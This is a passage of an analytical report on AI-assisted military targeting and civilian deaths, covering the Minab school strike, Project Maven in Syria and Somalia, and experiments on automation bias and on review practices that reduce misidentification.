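The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in carrying it out, communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. He also said that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but that viewers would notice the child only if they were looking for one. The bias persisted after the strike, when officials at first cited a second explosion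 as a sign that the car had carried a bomb. The military later judged that a propane tank had probably caused the explosion.

No public evidence shows that AI played any part. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* raises a "very real possibility" that software searching the drone video matched the scene to a car-bomb template and proposed the attack, but concedes that outsiders can't know how the military selected the target. The suspicion has some basis, since Maven grew out of the search for car bombs, according to the article. The article also calls confirmation bias a common problem with AI, but Said was describing a human failing that long predates AI. His refusal to disclose methods is weak evidence too, because militaries keep surveillance methods secret whether or not those methods involve AI.

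Just Security compares the Kabul strike with one in southern Lebanon in November 2023, when an Israeli missile hit a family's car after they had loaded it with jugs of water, killing a grandmother and three of her granddaughters. It suspects that AI was involved in both strikes. The two similar mistakes suggest that "people loading heavy containers into a car" is a bad proxy for a bomb in places where families flee and running water fails. But they are poor evidence of a shared algorithm, since people who have learned to watch for car bombs can make the same inference from the same picture.

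On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in a marked convoy in Gaza. The army said its personnel had mistaken a worker's bag for a gun, and that the drone's camera could not pick up the charity's logos in the dark. It attributed the attack to mistakes by its officers, and no role for AI is publicly known.

### Barisha, October 2019

Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book, reports specifically what the software did in one earlier case. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance aircraft and sensors were trained on the compound. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that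 the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If the account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. A test of vehicle detection would count this as a success, but the detection didn't show who was inside or why they were there. The commander's most obvious clues were that the vehicle was moving at night and was close to a raid on the most wanted man in the region. Those clues fit a gunman coming to help al-Baghdadi as well as a local resident driving home.

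Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which overstates the facts he gives. The software reportedly drew attention to the vehicle, and a person then judged it a threat. Without Maven, the commander might never have noticed the car, or a human observer might have spotted it a few seconds later with the same result.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while classes were in session. Hindustan Times, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and that 123 children died. The investigative outlet Drop Site News put the dead at 156 or more, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). UN and Iranian officials gave a total of at least 168,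 according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

The site's label had once been correct, because the school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school was still less than 100 yards from the IRGC's naval installation. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, adds that the school had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. All of these were visible from above years before the attack. The school could also be found through an ordinary internet search, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

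At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the information never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

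That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data were already 10 or 20 years old.

Such a list becomes dangerous even if sites change use slowly. Suppose that each year 1 in 500 military sites passes into civilian use and nobody corrects the entry. After ten years, about 2 per cent of the labels are wrong (1 − 0.998¹⁰), or 20 sites on a list of 1,000. All 20 labels may have been accurate when they were entered, so reviewing the analysts' original work would not reveal the errors.

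Outdated imagery was only part of the problem. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military relied on seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, after the wall was built. A reviewer could therefore have seen the separation in those images, but only by looking for it or by comparing them with images from before the wall.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly beforehand, which left only days to assess and approve the targets. If ten teams had worked around the clock for three days, they would have had about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets to cover the intelligence file, the imagery, the choice of weapon and the legal review.

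Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders still reviewed the target, and investigators found that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Because these reviews started from the same information, they gave much less protection than the same number of independent reviews would have. If five reviewers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching an outdated label and worked from separate evidence, all five would miss it about 3 per cent of the time. That chance could stay close to 50 per cent if they all relied on the same database entry.

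The legal presumption that protects schools in case of doubt also did not come into play at Minab, because the reviewers had no doubt about the target and did not know that the building was a school.

Two further checks might have helped. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Civilian-protection staff might also have asked questions, but nobody from US Central Command's team looked at the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the command had cut that team from ten people to one after the Pentagon dismantled the wider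 programme in 2025.

### Did people or software fail at Minab?

Reporters initially suspected AI because the military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System in the campaign. This product is much broader than Maven's original image recognisers. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen, suggests and ranks possible targets, and helps plan strikes. It also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which summarised documents. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

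Former officers and people familiar with the campaign rejected the suspicion in March. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. They said the Minab compound was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and probably came from a list that Central Command had built up over decades. AI at that time mainly helped to find unknown or moving targets. The sources said that analysts had either missed the public information about the school or failed to put it into the database. Later reporting about the 2019 note shows that at least one analyst saw the changes and that they did not reach the database.

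The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a larger role for AI. They said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates that its software failed. After the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that in February Maven did this poorly or not at all.

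The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong label was a human and bureaucratic failure that began years before the war, and no public reporting shows that software chose the school independently. The officials' complaint is about the last stage, when reviewers may have checked less carefully because they thought the system had already checked. If so, they were relying on a safeguard that the supplier says it was never responsible for providing. It is unclear whether those reviewers would have compared old and new images without Maven, since they had about 1,000 targets to clear in days and might not have had time.

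According to Albergotti, human reviewers look over each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images and pick out changes, which such software does fairly well. But a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to notice an anomaly, so the procedure could have failed without anyone breaking a rule. It is not known whether anyone requested the comparison.

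Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make this kind of error because it can take in far more information than people can. A test published in November 2026 counts against part of that argument. Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, gave hypothetical targeting tasks to models from eight developers. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, many of the models regularly classified the Minab school as a military objective, even from satellite images taken as recently as 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often.

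Anthropic objected that the test measures Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation. That objection is fair, and the test doesn't refute the other half of Albergotti's argument, because a system that searched business listings might well have found the school. But the test does undermine the idea that a general-purpose model would have noticed the playground and drawn the right conclusion.

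Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Such a shortage fits both accounts, because it leaves fewer people to maintain the records and gives those who remain more reason to hope that software will do it for them.

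### The inquiries

President Trump at first said, without evidence, that Iran had hit the school. A preliminary Pentagon investigation then found that the United States was responsible, as NPR confirmed. The full inquiry began in March. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

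The Pentagon had not published the inquiry when Bloomberg described its findings in September, so Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed officials. In mid-October, sources said that advisers to the defense secretary planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, although a Pentagon official called it ongoing. Draft defense bills in both houses of Congress would require the report's release, but by early December 2026 no news of a release had appeared.

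In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported to the Human Rights Council that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The finding covers Minab and a second February strike, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times.

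"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not legally binding. The mission's charge is also narrower than the claim that Americans knowingly aimed at a school. An attack can be indiscriminate even if nobody wished to harm civilians, so the steps the planners took or skipped in verifying the target matter a great deal to the legal case.

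### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept tried to answer that question for Somalia by comparing the two years before December 2017, when American special forces there received Maven's image recognition, with the two years after. The December 2017 date comes from Manson's reporting, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) places the software at Baledogle airbase. The first two rows and the last row of this table give figures relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the third row is calculated from them by division.

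| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the greater number of strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

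The change in the last row, from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), could be chance. If the underlying risk had not changed and the strikes were independent, a gap of that size would still appear about one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Forces could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, the country's main insurgent group. Previously, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Approval moved to lower levels of command,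 and the military made more use of private contractors.

Each of these changes could increase both strikes and mistakes. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US Africa Command, said the looser rules let the military attack targets faster. A participant in the campaign told The Continent (*A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*) that there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". He said a strike in Afghanistan normally had to pass five checks, such as whether civilians were absent or whether the target had met a known militant. Strikes in Somalia had to pass fewer, and he never worked out which ones counted.

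In April 2018, after Maven's arrival, an American task force killed a woman and her young daughter, having mistaken them for one adult man, according to Pulitzer Center (2023). The family says it has never received compensation or an apology. Software may have processed the video, but AI is not known to have contributed to the mistake. The causes given in published accounts are flawed intelligence, misread video and loose rules.

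The death counts are uncertain too. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* covers 2007 to late 2025 and lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. Local reports allege 244 to 407, and US forces have confirmed 5. The minimum for the four years in the Maven comparison is 104 (25 + 79), which is higher than the archived minimum of 91 for almost 19 years. The comparison must therefore include weaker reports than the archived total does, or use a newer version of the records.

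Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) reports that New America, a Washington think tank, attributes 6 to 31 civilian deaths to 219 strikes during Trump's first term. Airwars' minimum for two of those four years is more than twice New America's maximum.

If records missed the same share of deaths in both periods, say half, the ratio would still be 3.2. But if journalists and human rights groups paid closer attention to Somalia once strikes became frequent, the recorded toll would rise faster than the real one.

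### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Recorded civilian deaths in Somalia did not fall after Maven arrived, either in total or per strike, so the raw figures are not evidence that AI targeting succeeded. Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, and does not claim that it caused the increase. Asked about the findings, Palantir said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its reply as reported contains no figures for Somalia.

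The figures cannot separate the effect of Maven from that of the new rules. The rules changed about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some 15 months under the old rules and 9 under the new ones. Monthly counts would help a little, because Maven could not have caused any rise in strikes and deaths between March and December 2017.

It is also unknown how much Maven was used. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so Maven was deployed but not used for part of the "after" period. The early models were unreliable in unfamiliar terrain, although their training included thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

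Comparing deaths per strike avoids blaming software for a president's decision to fight harder, but it could also leave out deaths that Maven caused. One purpose of Maven was to find more targets and speed up attacks. If it succeeded, some of the additional strikes, and the deaths they caused, were effects of Maven. The totals don't show whether this happened or whether the new rules produced all the extra strikes, in which case it would be unfair to count those deaths against Maven.

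A better study would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Even that could mislead, because commanders might use the software mainly in harder cases, such as raids at night or in thick bush, where more civilians would die with or without it. Another study could check whether deaths also rose in a second country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven was absent. Parts of Yemen received the same designation in 2017 and might be suitable, if Maven was not in use there. Both designs require the Pentagon to disclose where and when its forces used AI, which it rarely does.

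## Do human reviewers catch a classifier's mistakes?

Records of real strikes rarely show what a reviewer would have decided without the machine. Experiments can show this, because researchers control when the machine is wrong and can ask people for their own answer first. Researchers look for automation bias and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust machine advice and reject it when it is right.

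### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

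In most test rounds, participants then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also told them that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was right about half the time, and participants could keep or change their answer.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. The last two figures are estimates from a statistical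 model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice even better than this suggests. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Wrong advice can do harm only if the first answer was right, so it probably had more chances to harm the cadets' answers.

The results for algorithm aversion are much less clear. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets, and conclude that the cadets were just as reluctant to follow correct advice. But the number of rounds they counted suggests that these rates include cases where the advice confirmed a correct first answer, and keeping such an answer doesn't indicate distrust. The cadets also made fewer mistakes for the advice to correct, so similar rates don't show that the two groups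 were equally reluctant.

The study also cannot show that military training reduced automation bias, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. The cadets had chosen a military career, were all at the same academy, and were more likely to be studying science or engineering. They took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. They also knew far more about AI, but in the statistical model AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, while being a cadet did. Something about the cadets seems to have made them less likely to follow wrong advice, and it may or may not have been their training. The number of errors is also small, as the cadets followed wrong AI advice only 20 times in the easier rounds.

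The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would make sense if the description were accurate, but the "tested" advisers in the experiment were wrong as often as the others. A commander who tells operators that a classifier has passed its tests may influence them in the same way, even if those tests took place in very different terrain.

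### Nine countries

The public group came from an earlier survey that used the same task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which covered about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the participant only about half the time, and people have little reason to change an answer that the advice supports. Participants therefore probably changed their answers close to 46 per cent of the time when the advice disagreed with them.

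Horowitz and Kahn expected that people who knew a little about AI would trust it most. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

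The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest and few participants were near the top of the index. Only 25 of 9,016 people answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly. A changed answer may also correct a mistake rather than reflect automation bias. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. Those in this group who understood AI better seem to have used its advice better.

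People also relied on the advice more when they had reason to doubt themselves. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Harder rounds raised the rate of change by 3 or 4 percentage points, but they appear to have combined a shorter time limit with more hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. In some of these rounds, a whole feature was invisible and participants could not check the advice. Relying on advice is reasonable in that situation, though the advice here was no more accurate than chance.

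### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments with a robot that gave random advice. In the first, 135 students sat in a room with either the robot or a life-sized projection of it. The second involved 423 Americans online. The researchers presented the task as a series of drone missions and showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike.

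On each of 12 missions, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol for "enemy" or "ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. When it introduced itself, the robot had said that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It disagreed with the participant half the time, regardless of who was right, and participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

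| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The fall in accuracy of roughly 20 points applies only to missions where the robot disagreed. Accuracy hardly changed on the others, so the loss over the whole task was about 9 points for the students and 12 for the online group, which is still large given that the robot's advice contained no information.

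When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100, even though the robot's opinion was random and so gave no evidence that they were right. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed became 8 or 9 points less confident.

Someone who is unsure should defer to an adviser who is usually right, and participants' initial confidence averaged only about 55. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. The online participants rated its ability at the task well above their own without having seen evidence of it. Making the robot more humanlike had little effect. Participants reversed their answers about 68 per cent of the time for a talking humanoid and 65 per cent for a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box.

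Participants deferred to the robot selectively. They were less likely to reverse a first answer if it was correct, and less likely to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may therefore be more resistant to bad advice to attack than to bad advice to hold fire. If that holds in real operations, it offers some protection against false positives, but participants still often relabelled a civilian as an enemy on the robot's advice.

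People seem more sceptical when a machine offers moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another considered the system useful for intelligence but not for advice. No participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But these are people's own explanations, and someone who distrusts a machine in principle can still be influenced by it. A reviewer with these views could also accept a machine's classification as fact and reserve moral judgement for the decision to strike, even though that decision depends on the classification.

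### Cue boxes on radar images

A US Air Force laboratory tested an aid that pointed to possible targets without naming them. See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, asked 12 volunteers to find a Scud missile launcher in synthetic aperture radar images with a resolution of about 4 feet. Every image contained the launcher, a German MAN truck that resembled it, and a smaller communications van. Each volunteer searched 180 images without help and the same images with four boxes that a detection algorithm had placed around suspicious spots. Half the volunteers saw the images with boxes first.

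Volunteers found the launcher 79 per cent of the time and took about five and a half seconds, with or without the boxes. But the boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 6. See and colleagues welcome this, arguing that operators need confidence in their work. It is dangerous when someone is approving an attack, because being more confident without being more accurate removes a reason to look again.

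The equal averages hide large differences between images. This table gives the percentage of images in which volunteers found the launcher.

| | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| Boxes on background only | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

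The boxes helped most when they marked all three vehicles and the surroundings were cluttered. With all three marked, volunteers found the launcher among scattered trees 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without help. When every box was on empty background, accuracy across all sites fell to 71 per cent and the average time rose to 8.3 seconds. See and colleagues conclude that an unreliable aid can be worse than no aid.

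That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. The first row covers all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different set of 60. The volunteers found the launcher in every open-ground image where all the boxes were wrong. Wrong boxes are unlikely to have helped them, so those images were probably easy. The images behind the low scores of 61 and 51 per cent may have been hard, because an algorithm is likely to miss vehicles that produce a faint or confusing echo, and people struggle with those too. The volunteers had also seen each group of images without boxes, which would allow a fair comparison, but the published results do not include one.

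The boxes created false confidence only in some cases. When all of them were wrong, average confidence was 3.9, slightly below the level without help, which suggests that volunteers noticed something was wrong. The more worrying case was scattered trees with boxes on both the launcher and the similar truck. Confidence was 4.3, compared with 3.1 without boxes, but accuracy was only 53 per cent. The other two of the four boxes marked background, and nothing about the boxes showed which one held the launcher.

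### Time limits and extra information

Other American experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, reviewed by See and colleagues, had more favourable results for people working with recognisers. In 1991, Kibbe and Weisgerber asked people to identify seven classes of ship in infrared images, with advice from a recogniser that was right 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. People did better with the advice, although the improvement was statistically significant only with the two more accurate versions. Even the least accurate version was useful in principle, because guessing among seven classes is right only 14 per cent of the time. Holbrook's robot was also right half the time, but its advice was no better than guessing because there were only two possible answers.

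Kibbe and Weisgerber also varied the time limit between 2 and 8 seconds and found no effect on accuracy. All the evidence in their task was in a single picture, so a few extra seconds may have added little. The experiment did not test reviewers who would have to open a file, watch old video or telephone another unit to find a mistake. That kind of review is impossible in the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think that report is probably incorrect.

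Too many false alarms can cancel the benefit of an aid. In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and colleagues, operators picked out the right target on radar with a probability of 0.67, both without help and with an aid that produced three false alarms per image. The probability rose to 0.90 when the aid produced only one false alarm per image.

Extra information about a machine's answer can help or mislead. In 1996, Entin, Entin and Serfaty compared three recognisers that marked possible targets in a scene. One showed the closest match in its library, another added a confidence rating, and a third ranked the three closest matches. People performed best with the ranked list when the recogniser was accurate, and worst with it when the recogniser gave many false alarms, though they still did better with any of these aids than alone. Kahn and colleagues also cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of explanations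 of AI advice more generally. It found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

### When the reviewer uses the same proxy

In all these experiments, participants had some evidence of their own, such as the shape of a tail or the memory of a symbol. A reviewer in a targeting cell may have only the evidence the classifier used. Suppose software flags a man because he often changes SIM cards, and the reviewer sees only the record of those changes. The reviewer can check that the software read the record correctly. But if the man is a trader who buys cheap cards, the correct record leads the reviewer to the same error the software made. A second look at the same accurate record has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so by Bayes' rule it should not raise the odds that he is a militant.

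In the invented road network from earlier, the classifier flags 45 of 50 weapons trucks and 95 of 950 harmless ones, so its precision is 32 per cent. An officer now reviews the 140 flagged trucks. Suppose that the officer, working alone, would also judge 90 per cent of each kind of truck correctly.

If the officer's errors are independent of the classifier's, the officer wrongly approves 10 per cent of the 95 harmless trucks, or 9.5 on average. The share of all harmless trucks that both get wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of r, that share becomes

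0.1 × 0.1 + r × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.09r.

By the same reasoning, both correctly identify a share of 0.81 + 0.09r of the weapons trucks.

| Correlation between errors | Weapons trucks approved | Harmless trucks approved | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 41.4 | 26.6 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 42.8 | 52.3 | 45% |
| 1 | 45.0 | 95.0 | 32% |

If the officer's errors are independent of the classifier's, the review removes nine in ten of the harmless trucks. At a correlation of 0.5 it removes fewer than half, and at 1 it removes none. The officer is equally skilled in every row and would score 90 per cent each time if tested alone. An army that tests its reviewers and its classifier separately therefore cannot tell how well they work together.

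A reviewer's errors become correlated with the classifier's when both rely on the same evidence, as with the SIM cards or the outdated database entry behind the strike on the Minab school. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer may also drift towards it. Holbrook and colleagues found that this influence can be strong. Participants' first answers matched the robot's random answers half the time, but after they heard the robot's answer, theirs matched it about 79 per cent of the time among the students and 83 per cent online. That corresponds to a rise from zero to roughly 0.6 in the correlation between their errors and the robot's.

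Hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has decided would stop it from influencing the reviewer, but both would still rely on the same evidence. They can, however, use different proxies when looking at the same image. If a recogniser has learned the texture of the grass while an analyst looks at the outline of the vehicle, the analyst has a good chance of noticing that a "tank" is a tractor. People and software are more likely to make the same mistake about allegiance or intent, where both may have only a pattern of behaviour to go on. Human review may therefore be better at catching mistakes about what an object is than about whose side a person is on.

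### From volunteers to trained crews

None of the main experiments studied a working crew on its own equipment. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military threat detection, and call for studies of people with relevant expertise. The volunteers in the radar study worked at an air base, but none had used such radar in operations. Trained crews might do better because they know what targets look like and how their sensors fail, or worse if they are trained to trust the system, as Patriot crews were.

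Another weakness is that the stakes were simulated. Participants said they took Holbrook's task seriously, and their reluctance to change a label from ally to enemy supports that. But no participant in these studies could die from holding fire too long, as a ship's crew can, and none had a superior who wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues add that standing orders may require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeys such an order makes the same mistake as one with automation bias, but for a reason that a survey of individuals cannot detect.

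In the aircraft and drone tasks, people gave their own answer before they received advice, but a reviewer in the field may see the software's label first. Someone who opens a file already labelled "militant" has no earlier answer to defend, and may find the label harder to resist. The aircraft task also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A reviewer makes this error by assuming that a building is empty because the software marked no civilians inside.

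The machine's error rate also matters. The advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong about half the time, and armies presumably try to field more accurate systems. More accurate advice does less harm when people follow it, but it can also make them less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen a classifier get hundreds of cases right may be less likely than the cadets were to catch its next mistake.

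## Which review practices reduce misidentification?

Reviewers tend to repeat a classifier's mistakes when they see its answer first or rely on the same evidence it used. A useful review practice must therefore give them different evidence, or a reason to look for it. Armies and researchers have proposed many such practices but tested few. This table lists the main ones, with rough estimates of the time each takes.

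| Practice | Failure it addresses | Time per decision | Best public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of evidence for and against | Clinging to a first guess, misreading a trend | Seconds | Small experiment on a larger aid |
| Independent second source | A faulty sensor or a wrong report | Seconds to days | Judgements by inquiries |
| Person assigned to disagree | Confirmation bias | Minutes to hours | An inquiry's recommendation |
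| Recheck of the target record | Outdated label | Minutes to hours | Recommendations and a supplier's claims |
| Alert for civilians or a swapped vehicle | Watching only the target, losing track of it | Seconds | Proposals, plus field trials for protective emblems |

### Displays that list evidence for and against

After the Stark and Vincennes disasters, the US Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, describe the problem it was meant to solve. An officer may have to follow several aircraft at once, each with as many as a dozen items of data, few of which mean much alone. Crews generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are warier of one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly in between. A low-flying aircraft may slow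 down to line up an attack or for some ordinary reason.

The researchers tried to solve this by showing how the data had changed and what each explanation would require. *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) describes seven windows from an early design. One graphed an aircraft's altitude, speed or distance over the previous 12 minutes. The Vincennes' crew had no such graph on their large screens, and a rising line would have contradicted the reports that flight 655 was descending. Another window listed possible intentions, the evidence for each and the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For example, to believe that flight 655 was an attacking fighter, an officer would have had to assume that its pilot had a reason to climb along an airline route.

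Later versions listed evidence for and against a track's current classification. According to Liebhaber and Feher, the designers wanted to make crews less likely to misclassify friendly or neutral aircraft and fire on them.

Rummel showed the windows to experienced captains and tactical action officers, and asked which designs they preferred and how useful each would be. He sorted the officers by style of use into "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users". The officers' ratings show what they are willing to use, but not whether the windows would help them identify more aircraft correctly.

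Kelly, Hutchins and Morrison reported a better test in 1996. Eight expert Navy teams worked through simulated peacekeeping scenarios near a coast, using their usual displays either alone or with the aid. With the aid, the teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

Those results suggest that the aid would help prevent another Stark. The main reported results don't include how often teams threatened or fired on harmless aircraft, which researchers would also need to know to judge whether the aid would prevent another Vincennes. The teams used the whole aid, so researchers can't tell from the test how much the lists of evidence contributed.

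Liebhaber and Feher's later guidelines recommend showing a threat as high, medium or low, with a graph of how the rating has changed. Air-defence officers had told them that a numerical rating implied more precision than the judgement had. In earlier interviews, officers had asked for raw data, alternative explanations and an indication of how common an event is. Knowing how common silent transponders are would help a crew judge one.

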